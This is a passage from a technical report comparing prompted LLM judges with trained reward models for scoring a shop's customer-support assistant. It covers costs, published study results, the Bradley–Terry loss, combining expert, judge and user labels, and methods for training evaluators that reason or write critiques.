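
| First-year cost | Prompted judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling 5,000 pairs at $2 each | None | $10,000 |
| Three weeks of engineering | None | $12,000 |
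| Upkeep: new labels and retraining | None | $8,000 |
| Total with one training run | $15,360 | $30,213 |
| Total with two runs | $30,720 | $30,427 |
| Total with three runs | $46,080 | $30,640 |

The break-even point is the extra fixed cost divided by the saving on each score:

$30,000 / ($0.003 − $0.00004) ≈ 10.1 million scores

So the shop would recover its money after about two such runs in a year. That number depends heavily on the judge's price. At 0.1 cents a score, the shop would need about 31 million scores, or six runs, to break even. *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) estimates that labelling 20,000 pairs with GPT-4 cost $363.97, or 1.8 cents a pair. At that price, the reward model would pay for itself a third of the way through the first run.

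Some judging methods need several calls per score. Scoring four replies one at a time takes four calls, but comparing every pair in both orders takes 12, which would raise the judge's bill for one run to about $46,000. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) adds that a judge's scores vary between attempts, so some items need many calls while others need only one.

But five million scores is a large run. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, trained a model to build websites with 35 updates of 3,072 attempts each, or about 107,500 scores. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, in *RLLM*, trained small policies for at most 1,000 steps with 32 prompts and eight responses each, which comes to 256,000 scores. At 0.3 cents each, a judge would score the second run for $768, and the shop would need about 40 runs of that size in a year to justify a reward model on cost. (Judging a website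 costs far more than judging a support reply, because the judge has to read thousands of lines of code.)

Ordinary monitoring is far below the break-even point. Scoring 1,000 live replies a day with the judge would cost about $1,100 a year, much less than the reward model's upkeep. If the shop drafted eight replies to every message and sent the best, the judge would cost about $8,800 a year, and the saving would barely cover the upkeep. Speed is a better reason to train a reward model in that case. A judge that writes 100 tokens a second would keep the customer waiting two seconds for its critique, while the reward model could score all eight drafts in under half a second.

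Slow judges can also make a training run impractical. Huang and colleagues measured 0.1 judgements a second from GPT-5 with reasoning on. At that rate, 5.12 million judgements would take more than a year and a half, although a developer can shorten this by sending many requests at once. The most accurate judge can also be too expensive, even when it is used only for measurement. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 agreed with human labels more closely than four other judges did, but it was too expensive to use at full scale, so the researchers used Kimi K3.

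### Trained and prompted evaluators compared

A few thousand examples from the right domain can train a better reward model than millions of general ones. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) trained scalar reward models to judge assistants that answer from retrieved documents, much as the shop's assistant answers from order records and policy pages. Such an assistant has to stick to the documents and say when they don't contain the information. The reward models had 7 to 24 billion parameters and were trained on 4,000 preference pairs. On 2,000 test cases, the best one chose the better response 75.2% of the time, compared with 59.7% for the best general reward model and 57.0% for one trained on 2.4 million general pairs. The gap was widest where the right response was to decline to answer. One general model preferred the refusal in only 8% of those cases.

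The 4,000 labels came from a language model, DeepSeek-V3, and Coman and colleagues did not check them against human judgements. The result shows that a model can learn a clear domain rule from a small set of labels, but it may learn less from the shop's thumbs-ups, because customers' clicks are much noisier than these labels. On a second test of the same kind of assistant, the new models scored 59% to 63% and the general ones 67% to 74%, reversing the ranking. Coman and colleagues attribute the reversal to a flaw in the test, because the general models scored almost as well without its documents. They may be right, but the reversal also shows how much a reward model's apparent advantage can depend on who chose the test cases.

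The study also tested prompted judges under a stricter rule. A judge had to pick the better response with the pair shown in both orders, so guessing would earn 25%, compared with 50% for a scalar reward model. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, scored 55.3%. To compare trained and prompted judges under the same rule, Coman and colleagues trained four models to name the better response in words. Training raised their scores from between 22% and 42% to between 47% and 54%, still below the much larger o1, which had only a prompt.

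Chi and colleagues made a more recent comparison using votes from real users. People on the website Arena asked for a web page or game, tried two versions and voted for one. The researchers trained a reward model on 20,160 of these votes, starting from Qwen3.5-9B, and tested it on 6,858 later votes from July 2026. An agent operated each page, and the evaluators received a recording along with the code. The reward model agreed with 70.2% of votes (the paper also gives 70.8%), and the best prompted judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with 69.1%. The test was difficult for the reward model because the pages came from newer systems than those in its training data. But Chi and colleagues chose their judges for low cost, so a stronger judge might have matched it. On the related task of finding broken features, accuracy rose from 65.2% with the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family to 71.1% with the largest.

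In that study, the information given to the evaluator mattered more than training. Adding the recordings raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 65.6%, with code alone, to 69.1%, a gain about two to three times the difference between the judge and the reward model. Coman and colleagues found a larger effect, with reward models scoring only 52% to 57% when their training data lacked the documents. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varied the information given to three judges on seven public benchmarks and found that it mattered more than the choice of judge, although the judges' prices differed 10- to 17-fold. If the shop's judge is making mistakes because it lacks the order record, training a reward model on the same incomplete text will not fix them.

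A judge may also detect the right qualities in a response but weight them wrongly. Cao and colleagues, whose work on expert disagreement came up earlier, used judges to compare responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. They then fitted a weight for each attribute to reference labels from 17 public datasets, leaving the judge unchanged. As an alternative, they fine-tuned four judges on the same labels with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

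| Change in accuracy (points) | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, 4,352 labels | +4.0 | +4.1 | +1.7 | +3.3 |
| Fine-tuning, 4,352 labels | +1.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −2.1 |
| Reweighting, full training set | +5.7 | +4.8 | +3.5 | +5.1 |
| Fine-tuning, full training set | +9.2 | +6.8 | +4.9 | +1.6 |

Reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges with 256 labels from each dataset, but fine-tuning won on three of them with the full data. Reweighting is also slow, because checking 87 attributes with the responses in both orders takes 174 calls per pair. At 0.3 cents a call, that is 52 cents a comparison, which the shop might accept for a monthly test but not for training. The version with six attributes needs only 12 calls and could give the shop most of the benefit.

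All of these studies measure agreement with labels. Whitehouse and colleagues went further and used each evaluator as the reward for training the same policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 mathematics problems without reference answers. They compared prompted models, scalar reward models and a generative reward model they had trained on 18,774 of the policy's own answers, labelled for correctness by a larger model. The table gives the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions after training with each evaluator.

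| Source of the reward | Policy's score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% |
| General scalar reward models, 8 billion parameters | 29.8% and 36.0% |
| Scalar reward model for mathematics, 7 billion | 36.1% |
| Prompted Qwen3-1.7B | 38.8% |
| Prompted GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3% |
| Prompted Qwen3-32B | 41.9% |
| Trained Qwen3-32B | 43.4% |

One of the general scalar models led a public ranking of reward models at the time, yet was less useful here than a prompted model a fraction of its size. Training raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on held-out answers from 70% to 81%, but the policy gained only 1.5 points, and on one of the five competitions the policy did better with the untrained judge. Training didn't improve the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained the larger judge on other models' answers, it became more accurate on those answers, but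 the policy didn't benefit.

These results favour judges that reason, as expected in mathematics, where a judge can work through the solution. The same may not be true for judging tact. On open-ended requests, the researchers compared only a prompted Qwen3-1.7B with two scalar models. The prompted judge produced the better policy on difficult prompts, but one of the scalar models was slightly ahead in creative writing, 15.8% to 14.7%. They did not test a trained judge on open-ended requests, so the study does not show which approach would work best for the shop.

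### How accuracy grows with labels

The most useful evidence for the shop would be a learning curve from one product, showing how a well-prompted judge and a reward model each improve as an expert's labels grow from 50 to 10,000. None of the studies here provides one, though they cover parts of that range with different tasks, models and measures.

Adding examples to a judge's prompt soon stops helping. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tried 0 to 15 randomly chosen examples on five datasets and found little change beyond three to five in most cases, although two Gemini models kept improving up to 15 on one dataset. Correcting a judge's scores takes more labels, and the gains also level off. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) found that such a correction came close to its best result with 100 labelled items on all three benchmarks, while methods that learned from the model's internal representations gained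 more from further labels. Cao and colleagues found that the gains from reweighting flattened after 128 to 256 labels on the three datasets where they plotted them.

Reward models need more labels, but perhaps fewer than people assume. Coman and colleagues' models beat most earlier scalar reward models when trained on 500 pairs and every earlier model when trained on 1,000, and they did best with 4,000. In Cao and colleagues' data, fine-tuning overtook reweighting somewhere between 4,352 labels and the full training set, which was more than eight times as large. It needed so many partly because the labels covered 17 datasets with different standards, so even the full set averaged only a little over 2,000 examples per standard. A shop with one expert is closer to Coman and colleagues' situation, but its labels are noisier.

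If these patterns carry over, a shop with under 100 labels should spend them on the prompt and the test set. With several hundred, it can try correcting or reweighting the judge's scores. With about 1,000 reliable pairs or more, it is worth training a reward model as an experiment. To see whether more data helps, the shop can train on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pairs and test each version on the same held-out set. If the model trained on 2,000 pairs is no better than the one trained on 1,000, more labels of the same kind probably won't help.

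### Options between a prompt and a reward model

The cheapest option is to keep the judge and continue adding corrections, for instance with the tool MemAlign. Evidence is mixed on whether more examples in a prompt help. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), adding examples worked less well than correcting the judge's output with a statistical model.

A shop can also use a reward model that someone else has trained. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 68.8% on tests of picking helpful and harmless responses, compared with 61.5% for a 27-billion-parameter model from the previous generation. These models cost almost nothing to run and need no labels. But the family's 8-billion-parameter model, which led the public ranking, did little to improve Whitehouse and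 colleagues' policy, so the shop should test such a model on its own pairs before trusting its ranking.

**Distilling the judge into a small model.** In distillation, the judge labels a large set of replies and developers train a small model to reproduce its verdicts. At 0.3 cents each, 20,000 labels would cost $60. But the small model inherits the judge's mistakes. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows mathematically how treating a judge's preferences as human ones can make the learned reward differ from what people want. The error can grow when developers pick the most informative comparisons to label, because mistakes that balance out across ordinary comparisons may not do so across the selected ones. The shop should distil only a judge that it has tested against the expert, and keep the expert's labels for testing the small model.

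**Distilling the judge into programs.** Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short programs, each scoring a response by a different set of features, such as whether the topic stays consistent from one passage to the next. They used 500 labelled pairs to discard the poor programs and weight the votes of the rest, which left fewer than 20 programs for each dataset. The programs' combined verdicts matched the reference labels 78.1% of the time on average over five public datasets. A prompted model with 13 billion parameters did about as well but was 47 times slower, and GPT-5 scored 85.7%. The system could also pass low-confidence cases to a language model. With small models, the combination often did best when it passed on 32% to 42% of cases, and it could then beat the language model alone.

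Huang and colleagues also trained a reward model on 20,000 pairs labeled by the programs. Writing the programs cost $7.21, while GPT-4's labels cost $363.97. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the model trained on the programs' labels scored 55.8% and the one trained on GPT-4's labels scored 52.2%. Guessing would score about 50%, so neither model had learned much that carried over to this test, though the paper presents the result as a success. On new examples from the original dataset, the model trained on GPT-4's labels scored higher, 97.2% to 92.2%, but GPT-4 had also supplied the reference labels for that test.

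The best feature of programs is that they are easy to read and edit. After a coding agent removed the programs' bonuses for bullet points and numbered lists, adding such formatting changed their verdict in 14% of cases, down from 23%, but the formatted response won slightly more often than before. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a few human labels noticeably improved programs that judged the relevance of search results, and more than half of the gain from 16 labels per topic came from the first four. At the shop, programs could take over the factual checks but not judge tact.

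**Fine-tuning a generative judge** keeps the written reasons, which help the shop see why a reply failed, but the shop still pays to generate them for every score. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 20,000 example judgements and then 20,000 preference pairs, and reports that this is 2% to 40% of the data used for leading generative judges. The shop has far less expert data, so most of its examples would have to come from another model.

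**Training the policy directly on preference pairs.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the assistant to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. It needs no reward model and none of the five million scores. But the assistant learns only from replies someone has already compared, and the shop still has no evaluator for monitoring or for choosing drafts. DPO also works poorly when labels are wrong. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a small classifier on a model's internal activity to label a preference dataset automatically. In a small human evaluation, a policy trained on those labels with DPO did worse than one trained on the 50,000 original labels. A policy trained on the automatic labels with IPO, a related method, won 76.2% of comparisons. A shop that plans to train on customer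 feedback this way should clean it first and try more than one method.

A team can also use both evaluators by sending the judge only the replies that the reward model is unsure about, as *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) proposes. If the shop's reward model passed 5% of the 5.12 million replies to the judge, the judge's bill would fall from $15,360 to $768. The saving is worthwhile only if the reward model is unsure about the replies it would get wrong, because the judge would never see a reply that the reward model confidently overrated.

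### Do better general models make training unnecessary?

General models have improved so quickly that many fine-tuned judges look like a temporary measure. In March 2024, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* found that fine-tuned judges did very well on their developers' own test sets but were not a general substitute for GPT-4. In September 2025, Coman and colleagues' trained generative models still scored below a prompted o1 from the year before. In the July 2026 data, an inexpensive prompted model came within two points of a reward model trained on 20,000 votes. A team that spends three months training a reward model could find that a vendor has released a better judge in the meantime. If that judge were also cheaper, the break-even point would move further away.

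The 2024 result is less discouraging for the shop than it sounds, because the shop needs an evaluator only for its own replies, and specialised models have done best on data similar to their training data. That range can be narrow. In *Human-Residual Steering*, the trained method's average error was 0.473 on the kind of data it had learned from and 0.850 on other datasets, where a simpler correction did better. Even the best general model must be given the shop's own standards, and a prompt can supply them if the expert can put them into words. Training helps most with preferences that show up consistently in her choices but that she can't state.

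The comparisons also use older models. Huang and colleagues' September 2026 paper names GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 as examples of frontier judges, but the strongest judge it tested was GPT-5. None of these studies compares the best judge of late 2026 with a reward model trained on thousands of labels from a single product.

Better general models also make better starting points for training, so trained reward models can improve along with prompted judges. The evidence conflicts on whether larger models gain more from training. In Whitehouse and colleagues' experiments, training made the 32-billion-parameter judge much more accurate but barely improved the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Cao and colleagues found the reverse in the Qwen3.5 family, where the gain from full fine-tuning fell from 9.2 points for the smallest model to 4.9 for the largest. If the second pattern holds for still larger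 models, the labels will add less with each generation, and the case for a reward model will depend increasingly on speed and price.

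## How is the reward model trained?

Suppose the shop decides to try training a reward model. It has a year of conversations, about 2,200 thumbs ratings, several thousand drafts that staff edited before sending, and the head of support's verdicts. Most of this can't be used for training as it is. The logs contain customers' names and addresses, and customers often ask the same few questions about parcels. Nearly every message also has only one reply, while a preference pair needs two replies to the same message.

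### From logs to preference pairs

Developers start by removing private data, because a model can memorise it and details such as a customer's address don't affect whether a reply is tactful. The shop should replace each detail with the same placeholder throughout the conversation and the order record. If a customer's name has one placeholder in her message and another in the reply, a good reply will seem to address the wrong person. Nie and colleagues, who train Meta's AI characters, run privacy checks and filter out unsafe conversations before annotators see any of the data. The shop should remove abuse but keep angry messages, because replies to angry customers are among those it most needs to score accurately.

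A random sample of the remaining conversations would contain thousands of near-copies of "Where's my order?" Nie and colleagues represent the meaning of each prompt as a list of numbers, group similar prompts, and drop near-copies. They then adjust the mix to match live traffic or to reach chosen targets. At least 10% of the conversations must be at their first turn, and no character can supply more than 3% of the total. The shop could likewise limit how many conversations come from one customer and set a minimum for rare but expensive problems, such as double charges.

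For the second reply, Nie and colleagues either sample from a pool of models or have a model rewrite the first reply using expert-designed prompts. The shop can ask its assistant for another draft. Staff edits already provide two versions, but if the better reply always comes from a person and the worse one from the assistant, the reward model can do well by recognising the staff's sign-offs and typing errors rather than judging quality. The shop should therefore include many pairs in which both replies come from the assistant.

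Nie and colleagues showed annotators the character's description, the conversation and the replies, and asked which reply was more engaging. They changed their other questions as new problems appeared, but always asked whether a reply refused something it should have answered and whether it used a stock phrase. Annotators also rewrote poor replies. The shop's labellers would also need the order record and the refund policy, and should see the two replies in random order.

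Developers also have to check that the winning replies don't share a superficial feature. Suppose the word "sorry" appears in 70% of the shop's winning replies and 30% of the losing ones. A rule that picked whichever reply contained the word, and guessed when both or neither did, could be right about 70% of the time. Nie and colleagues count such features in winning and losing replies, and discard pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis. This can remove useful examples, since a longer reply sometimes wins because it contains something the customer needed. The shop can instead add pairs in which both replies apologise but only one deals with the problem.

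Extra pairs can also correct a bias that developers find later. Meta's reward model favoured English replies even when the user wrote in Hindi, so the team collected more preference pairs to correct this. They also changed the chat model's other training data. On a set of difficult cases, the chat model's rate of answering in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, though the extra pairs account for only part of that drop.

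### The loss for preference pairs

Most scalar reward models learn from these pairs using the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It converts the gap between two scores into the probability that people would prefer reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the model's scores for the two replies, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%. During training, the loss for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reply people chose:

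loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

For the message about the late birthday bike, the model scores a warm reply 1.2 and a cold one 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives a predicted probability of about 0.69 that the labeller prefers the warm reply. If the labeller did choose the warm reply, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If they chose the cold one, which the model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is about 1.17.

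Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, which raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. The strength of the push on the gap between the scores equals the probability the model gave to the opposite of the label, which is 0.31 for the first label and 0.69 for the reversed one. If the reversed label was a mistake, it pushes more than twice as hard as the correct label would. A correct label on a pair with a gap of 4 barely changes the model, because the push is only 0.02.

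Conflicting labels push the score gap in opposite directions until they balance. If 73% of labellers prefer the warm reply in pairs like this one, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 1.0. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed at that 73% rate. If labellers always agree, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so the model keeps widening it. Developers therefore keep some pairs out of training and stop when the loss on those pairs begins to rise.

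A preference label records which reply won, but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that a Bradley–Terry model therefore relies on whatever winning replies tend to have in common. If most of them are detailed, the model may learn to reward detail even where it adds nothing. More labels of the same kind won't fix this, so developers need to balance length and style before training.

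Nie and colleagues also train a model that reads both replies together and predicts the winner. They use the model that scores replies separately to train the chat model, and use both models to compare a new version of the chat model with an old one.

### Feedback on a single reply

A thumbs-up applies to one reply, so it can't go into the Bradley–Terry loss without a second reply to compare. Nie and colleagues train a separate classifier for most of their user signals, using a binary loss. With u for the model's raw score, and s equal to 1 if the user gave the signal and 0 otherwise, it is:

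loss = −[s log σ(u) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(u))]

If the model predicts a 2% chance of a thumbs-up, its loss is 3.91 when the thumbs-up comes and 0.02 when it doesn't. When a signal is rare, a model can have a low average loss without learning to tell replies apart. At the 0.1% rate of Love reactions on Meta AI, a model that predicted 0.1% for every reply would have an average loss of about 0.008.

This is why Han and colleagues raised the share of positives to 10%, and why their model's scores need correcting for live traffic. To get from 0.1% to 10%, developers could take a million logged replies and keep all 1,000 positives and a random 9,000 of the 999,000 negatives, or one in 111. Among replies that the trained model gives a 50% chance of being positive, the training set has one negative for each positive. Live traffic has 111 negatives for each positive among replies with that score, so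 the true rate is 1 in 112, or about 0.9%.

The same reasoning works for any prediction if developers use odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

live odds = predicted odds × (0.001 / 0.999) / (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ predicted odds / 111

| Model's prediction | Chance in live traffic |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |

The correction doesn't change the ranking of replies, so the shop could skip it when choosing the draft with the highest predicted chance of a thumbs-up. The shop would need it to forecast how many thumbs-ups a new version of the assistant will receive, or to add the prediction to another score. The formula also assumes that developers discarded negatives at random. If they kept the negatives that looked most like positives, a 50% prediction would no longer correspond to 0.9%.

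If the shop treated silence as a negative label, its model would have the problems described earlier. It could instead train a small classifier on its about 2,200 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and leave out the replies that got no rating. That classifier would still learn which replies prompt a click, so it should have only a small influence on the final score.

### Combining expert, judge and user labels

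Suppose the head of support has labelled 1,000 pairs, the prompted judge has labelled 20,000, and staff edits provide another 3,000. The shop should first set aside half of the head of support's pairs for testing. If it pools the remaining 500 with the others, they make up about 2% of the training data. Where the head of support and the judge disagree, the reward model will usually learn the judge's preference, because the judge labelled far more pairs.

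Developers can multiply the loss on each expert pair by a weight. A weight of 10 would raise the expert's share of the total to about 18%, but that can still be too little where she and the judge disagree. For example, some pairs may contain a warm reply and a cold one that opens with "We apologise for any inconvenience". If the judge has picked the cold reply in 200 such pairs and the expert has picked the warm one in five, a weight of 10 makes her five labels count as 50 against the judge's 200. Her labels would need a weight above 40 to outweigh the judge's, and a model trained with such a high weight could end up memorising her pairs. It would be better to remove the judge's labels on pairs of this kind and ask her to label more of them.

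How much harm the judge's mistakes do depends on whether they are random. Suppose two judges each label 80% of pairs correctly. The first makes its mistakes at random, so the better reply wins about 80% of the time in every kind of pair. A reward model trained on enough of these labels will rank the replies correctly, although its score gaps will be smaller than they should be. The second judge makes all its mistakes on the one-fifth of pairs that compare a formulaic apology with a real one, and it gets every one of those pairs wrong. A reward model trained on its labels will learn the same mistake. Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes, and their overall agreement with the expert doesn't reveal how random their mistakes are.

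Testing on the judge's own labels would hide the problem completely. A perfect copy of the second judge would score 100% on such a test and 80% on the expert's labels. This is the main reason to keep expert pairs for testing, even when there are so few that the developers want to train on them.

User signals and the other labels measure different things, so developers often train a separate model for the user signals. Nie and colleagues train their preference models from a 70-billion-parameter language model and mostly use an 8-billion-parameter one for the user signals. They rely mainly on the preference model, partly because they can control the quality and mix of its labels. A separate model is easy to retrain or remove if it turns out to reward responses for saying goodbye, but it adds computation to every score.

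A cheaper design uses one model with several heads, which are small output layers on top of the same network. One head could predict the expert's preferences, another the judge's, and a third the chance of a thumbs-up. Each score would cost the shop little more than running one model, but the noisy signals would also affect the shared network.

With either design, developers have to put the outputs on a similar scale and then combine them, usually as a weighted sum. If preference scores for different drafts of a reply vary by two or three points and predicted thumbs-up rates vary by 0.01, a weight of 0.3 on the thumbs-up rate will have almost no effect. The shop can use the expert's test pairs to help choose the weights, but it needs to replace any pairs it uses this way before the final test.

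### One annotator or three?

Having three people label each pair would remove many labelling mistakes, but the same money would then pay for only a third as many pairs. Nie and colleagues tested this tradeoff on pairs sampled from their users' conversations, each labelled by three annotators. They trained models on only the pairs with unanimous labels, on all three labels for every pair, including conflicting ones, or on one randomly chosen label per pair. They tested each model on single random labels and on unanimous pairs.

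| Training labels | Separate scores: single-label test | Separate scores: unanimous test | Both replies together: single-label test | Both replies together: unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

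Training on single labels worked about as well as training on unanimous ones, but single labels made a poor test. In the models that scored replies separately, training raised accuracy by about four percentage points on the unanimous pairs and by at most 1.2 points on the single-label pairs. A team with only the single-label test could easily have concluded that its training had failed.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of e + a(1 − 2e). With 30% of labels wrong, an improvement from 67% to 71% looks like one from 56.8% to 58.4%, and the shop would need about six times as many test pairs to detect it. During training, wrong labels partly cancel because the model learns from many similar pairs. In a test, more pairs make the measured accuracy more precise, but the gain still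 looks smaller than it is.

The unanimous pairs are probably easier than average, so a model's accuracy on them will overstate how often it is right on live replies. They are more useful for comparing versions of the model. Nie and colleagues had annotators judge how engaging a reply was, and they warn that factual judgements may need stricter agreement in the training data too. On this evidence, a team with a budget for 6,000 labels might put 3,000 into training pairs with one label each and the rest into 1,000 test pairs with three labels each. If the test must reflect one expert's standard, she can label the test pairs twice, some weeks apart, and the developers can compare models on the pairs where her two verdicts match.

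### Testing before use

Developers usually start with a random split, in which the test pairs come from the same months as the training pairs. The shop should split by customer, putting all of a customer's pairs in the same set. Otherwise, two turns of one conversation can end up in different sets and make the test too easy. If the model does badly even on a random split, either it has failed to learn from its labels or the labels are too noisy to measure what it learned.

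Replies and customers' problems change over time, so the shop also needs to hold back its most recent month from training and use it as a test. Nie and colleagues' reward models were much less accurate on later batches than on the batches they had trained on. Neither test can reveal a mistake that the judge made throughout the year, so the expert's pairs remain the most important test.

Developers should also compare the model with a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer reply. If the rule gets 68% of the pairs right and the reward model gets 70%, the training has achieved little. They can then test the model on only the pairs in which the expert preferred the shorter reply, all of which the rule gets wrong. They can also check the model's probabilities. Among pairs for which the model predicts a 70% preference for one reply, the expert should choose that reply about 70% of the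 time.

### Training an evaluator that reasons

A generative reward model produces text, so its developers need to teach it to reason about replies when their data contains only verdicts. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) first built a small set of good examples from 10,000 preference pairs. They kept the pairs that a judge got wrong at least once in three attempts, then removed near-duplicates and pairs with doubtful labels, leaving 707. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length, wrote out its reasoning for each pair, and the researchers trained smaller models to imitate that reasoning.

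After this start, the models learn from ordinary preference pairs by one of two methods. In the offline method, a second model is given a verdict and writes reasoning to fit it. It supplies wrong reasoning when the evaluator reaches the right verdict, and right reasoning when the evaluator is wrong. The evaluator then trains on these contrasting examples with DPO, while also learning to imitate the good ones. In the online method, the evaluator makes several attempts at each pair, earning a point for the correct verdict and a penalty for the wrong format. Reinforcement learning then makes the reasoning in its better attempts more likely.

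The table shows accuracy on the general test RewardBench. All the rows below the second use the same public dataset of under 10,000 pairs.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted for a verdict | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| Imitation of the 707 examples | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Imitation of correct verdicts, no reasoning | 54.6% | 83.5% |
| Imitation of correct reasoning and verdicts | 74.8% | 79.8% |
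| Bradley–Terry scalar model | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Think-J | 84.1% | 85.3% |

Think-J's advantage over a scalar model is tiny for Llama and eight points for Qwen. The Qwen gap is partly due to a weak baseline, since the Qwen scalar model did no better than the same model with only a prompt. The paper also reports whichever of its two methods scored higher, which slightly inflates Think-J's results. For a team with clean labels, these results are a modest reason to use written reasoning.

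The case for Think-J over a scalar model is stronger when labels are poor. Huang and colleagues divided another dataset into four groups by estimated quality and trained both Think-J and scalar models on each. On the two better groups, scalar models did as well as Think-J or better. On the two worse groups, the scalar models' accuracy fell sharply, even below random guessing, while Think-J's stayed fairly stable. User feedback is closer to the worse groups. However, the researchers estimated quality with another reward model, and the mistakes such a model can detect may differ from those customers make.

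Training a judge to imitate good reasoning was much less effective than training it on good and bad reasoning together. Mahan and colleagues had found the same in 2024. When they trained their judge only on its own reasoning that had led to correct verdicts, it became no more accurate on pairs like those in training. The gain described earlier came only when they also trained it to avoid the kind of reasoning that had led to wrong verdicts. A Bradley–Terry model did about as well as this generative judge on pairs like those in training, but worse on unfamiliar ones.

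### Answering the question before judging

A model may be able to solve a question and still misjudge answers to it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *S2J* that several models misjudged answers to 15% to 35% of the questions they could solve themselves. One model worked out that the coordinates in a mathematics problem added up to 10, but when acting as judge it approved an answer of 4 and criticised the correct one.

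To address this, the researchers make the evaluator write its own answer before it compares the candidates, and they reward both steps. The evaluator gets half a point each for a correct answer and a correct verdict. Creative tasks have no correct answer, so an existing scalar reward model scores the evaluator's response and the two candidates. The evaluator gets the half-point for its answer if its score is closer to the better candidate's than to the worse one's. The researchers withhold this half-point when the scalar model ranks the two candidates wrongly, because its scores are then hard to trust.

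One study trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 pairs and measured the model's accuracy on questions with correct answers, its agreement with human preferences, and the share of questions it could solve but misjudged.

| Reward | Correct answers | Human preferences | Solved but misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% | 60.4% | 37.3% |
| Own answer only | 53.4% | 52.5% | 44.5% |
| Verdict only | 62.5% | 62.7% | 30.4% |
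| Both | 65.5% | 64.3% | 21.1% |

Rewarding the model's own answer helped only when combined with a reward for the verdict. When Sun and colleagues trained the evaluator on mathematics alone, its agreement with human preferences fell from 60.4% to 54.7%, then recovered once they added pairs that people had labelled. A shop that trains its evaluator mainly on refund calculations, because they are easy to check, might therefore make it worse at judging tact.

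With this method, the shop's evaluator would draft its own reply to the father of the boy whose bike is late, then compare the two candidate replies. The draft might help it detect that one candidate omits what happens if the shop misses Friday too. But to reward the draft, the shop would need a scalar model that can already identify a good reply, and it is still trying to build one for tact.

### Training on critiques

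Rewarding only the verdict can also reward lucky guesses and bad reasoning. With two candidates, an evaluator that guesses will be right about half the time. In an example from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. An evaluator calls both factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. The human annotator also chose the first, but did so because the second contained historical errors. Training on verdicts alone would give this evaluator full reward even though it missed those errors.

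The researchers compared models' critiques with those of human annotators and found that models often gave a correct verdict with a flawed critique. By their measure, the rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a specialised evaluator with 7 billion parameters. Some of the critiques counted as flawed may have been reasonable objections that the annotator didn't raise.

To reward better reasons, the researchers have GPT-5 mini extract the main points from the human critique and the evaluator's critique and measure how well they match. The measure is F1, which combines recall (the share of the human's points that the evaluator found) and precision (the share of the evaluator's points that the human also made). A correct verdict earns one point, plus a bonus if F1 is above 0.5. A wrong verdict earns nothing, regardless of the critique. On 49 examples hand-labelled by the researchers, this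 matching correctly identified good and bad critiques 86% of the time. Asking GPT-5 mini directly whether a critique was sound gave the right answer only 49% of the time, so the human critique supplied most of the useful information.

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the others, the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward that a critique would have earned, and kept updating it as the evaluator's writing changed. In a smaller experiment, half of the pairs had critiques, and on the other half the evaluator was rewarded for its verdict alone. This mixture did worse than ignoring the critiques. The evaluator averaged 53.5% over seven tests with the mixture, 54.9% when a fixed MetaRM supplied the missing rewards, and 55.5% when MetaRM kept learning. When only some pairs have critiques, using a different reward for those pairs can therefore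 make the evaluator worse.

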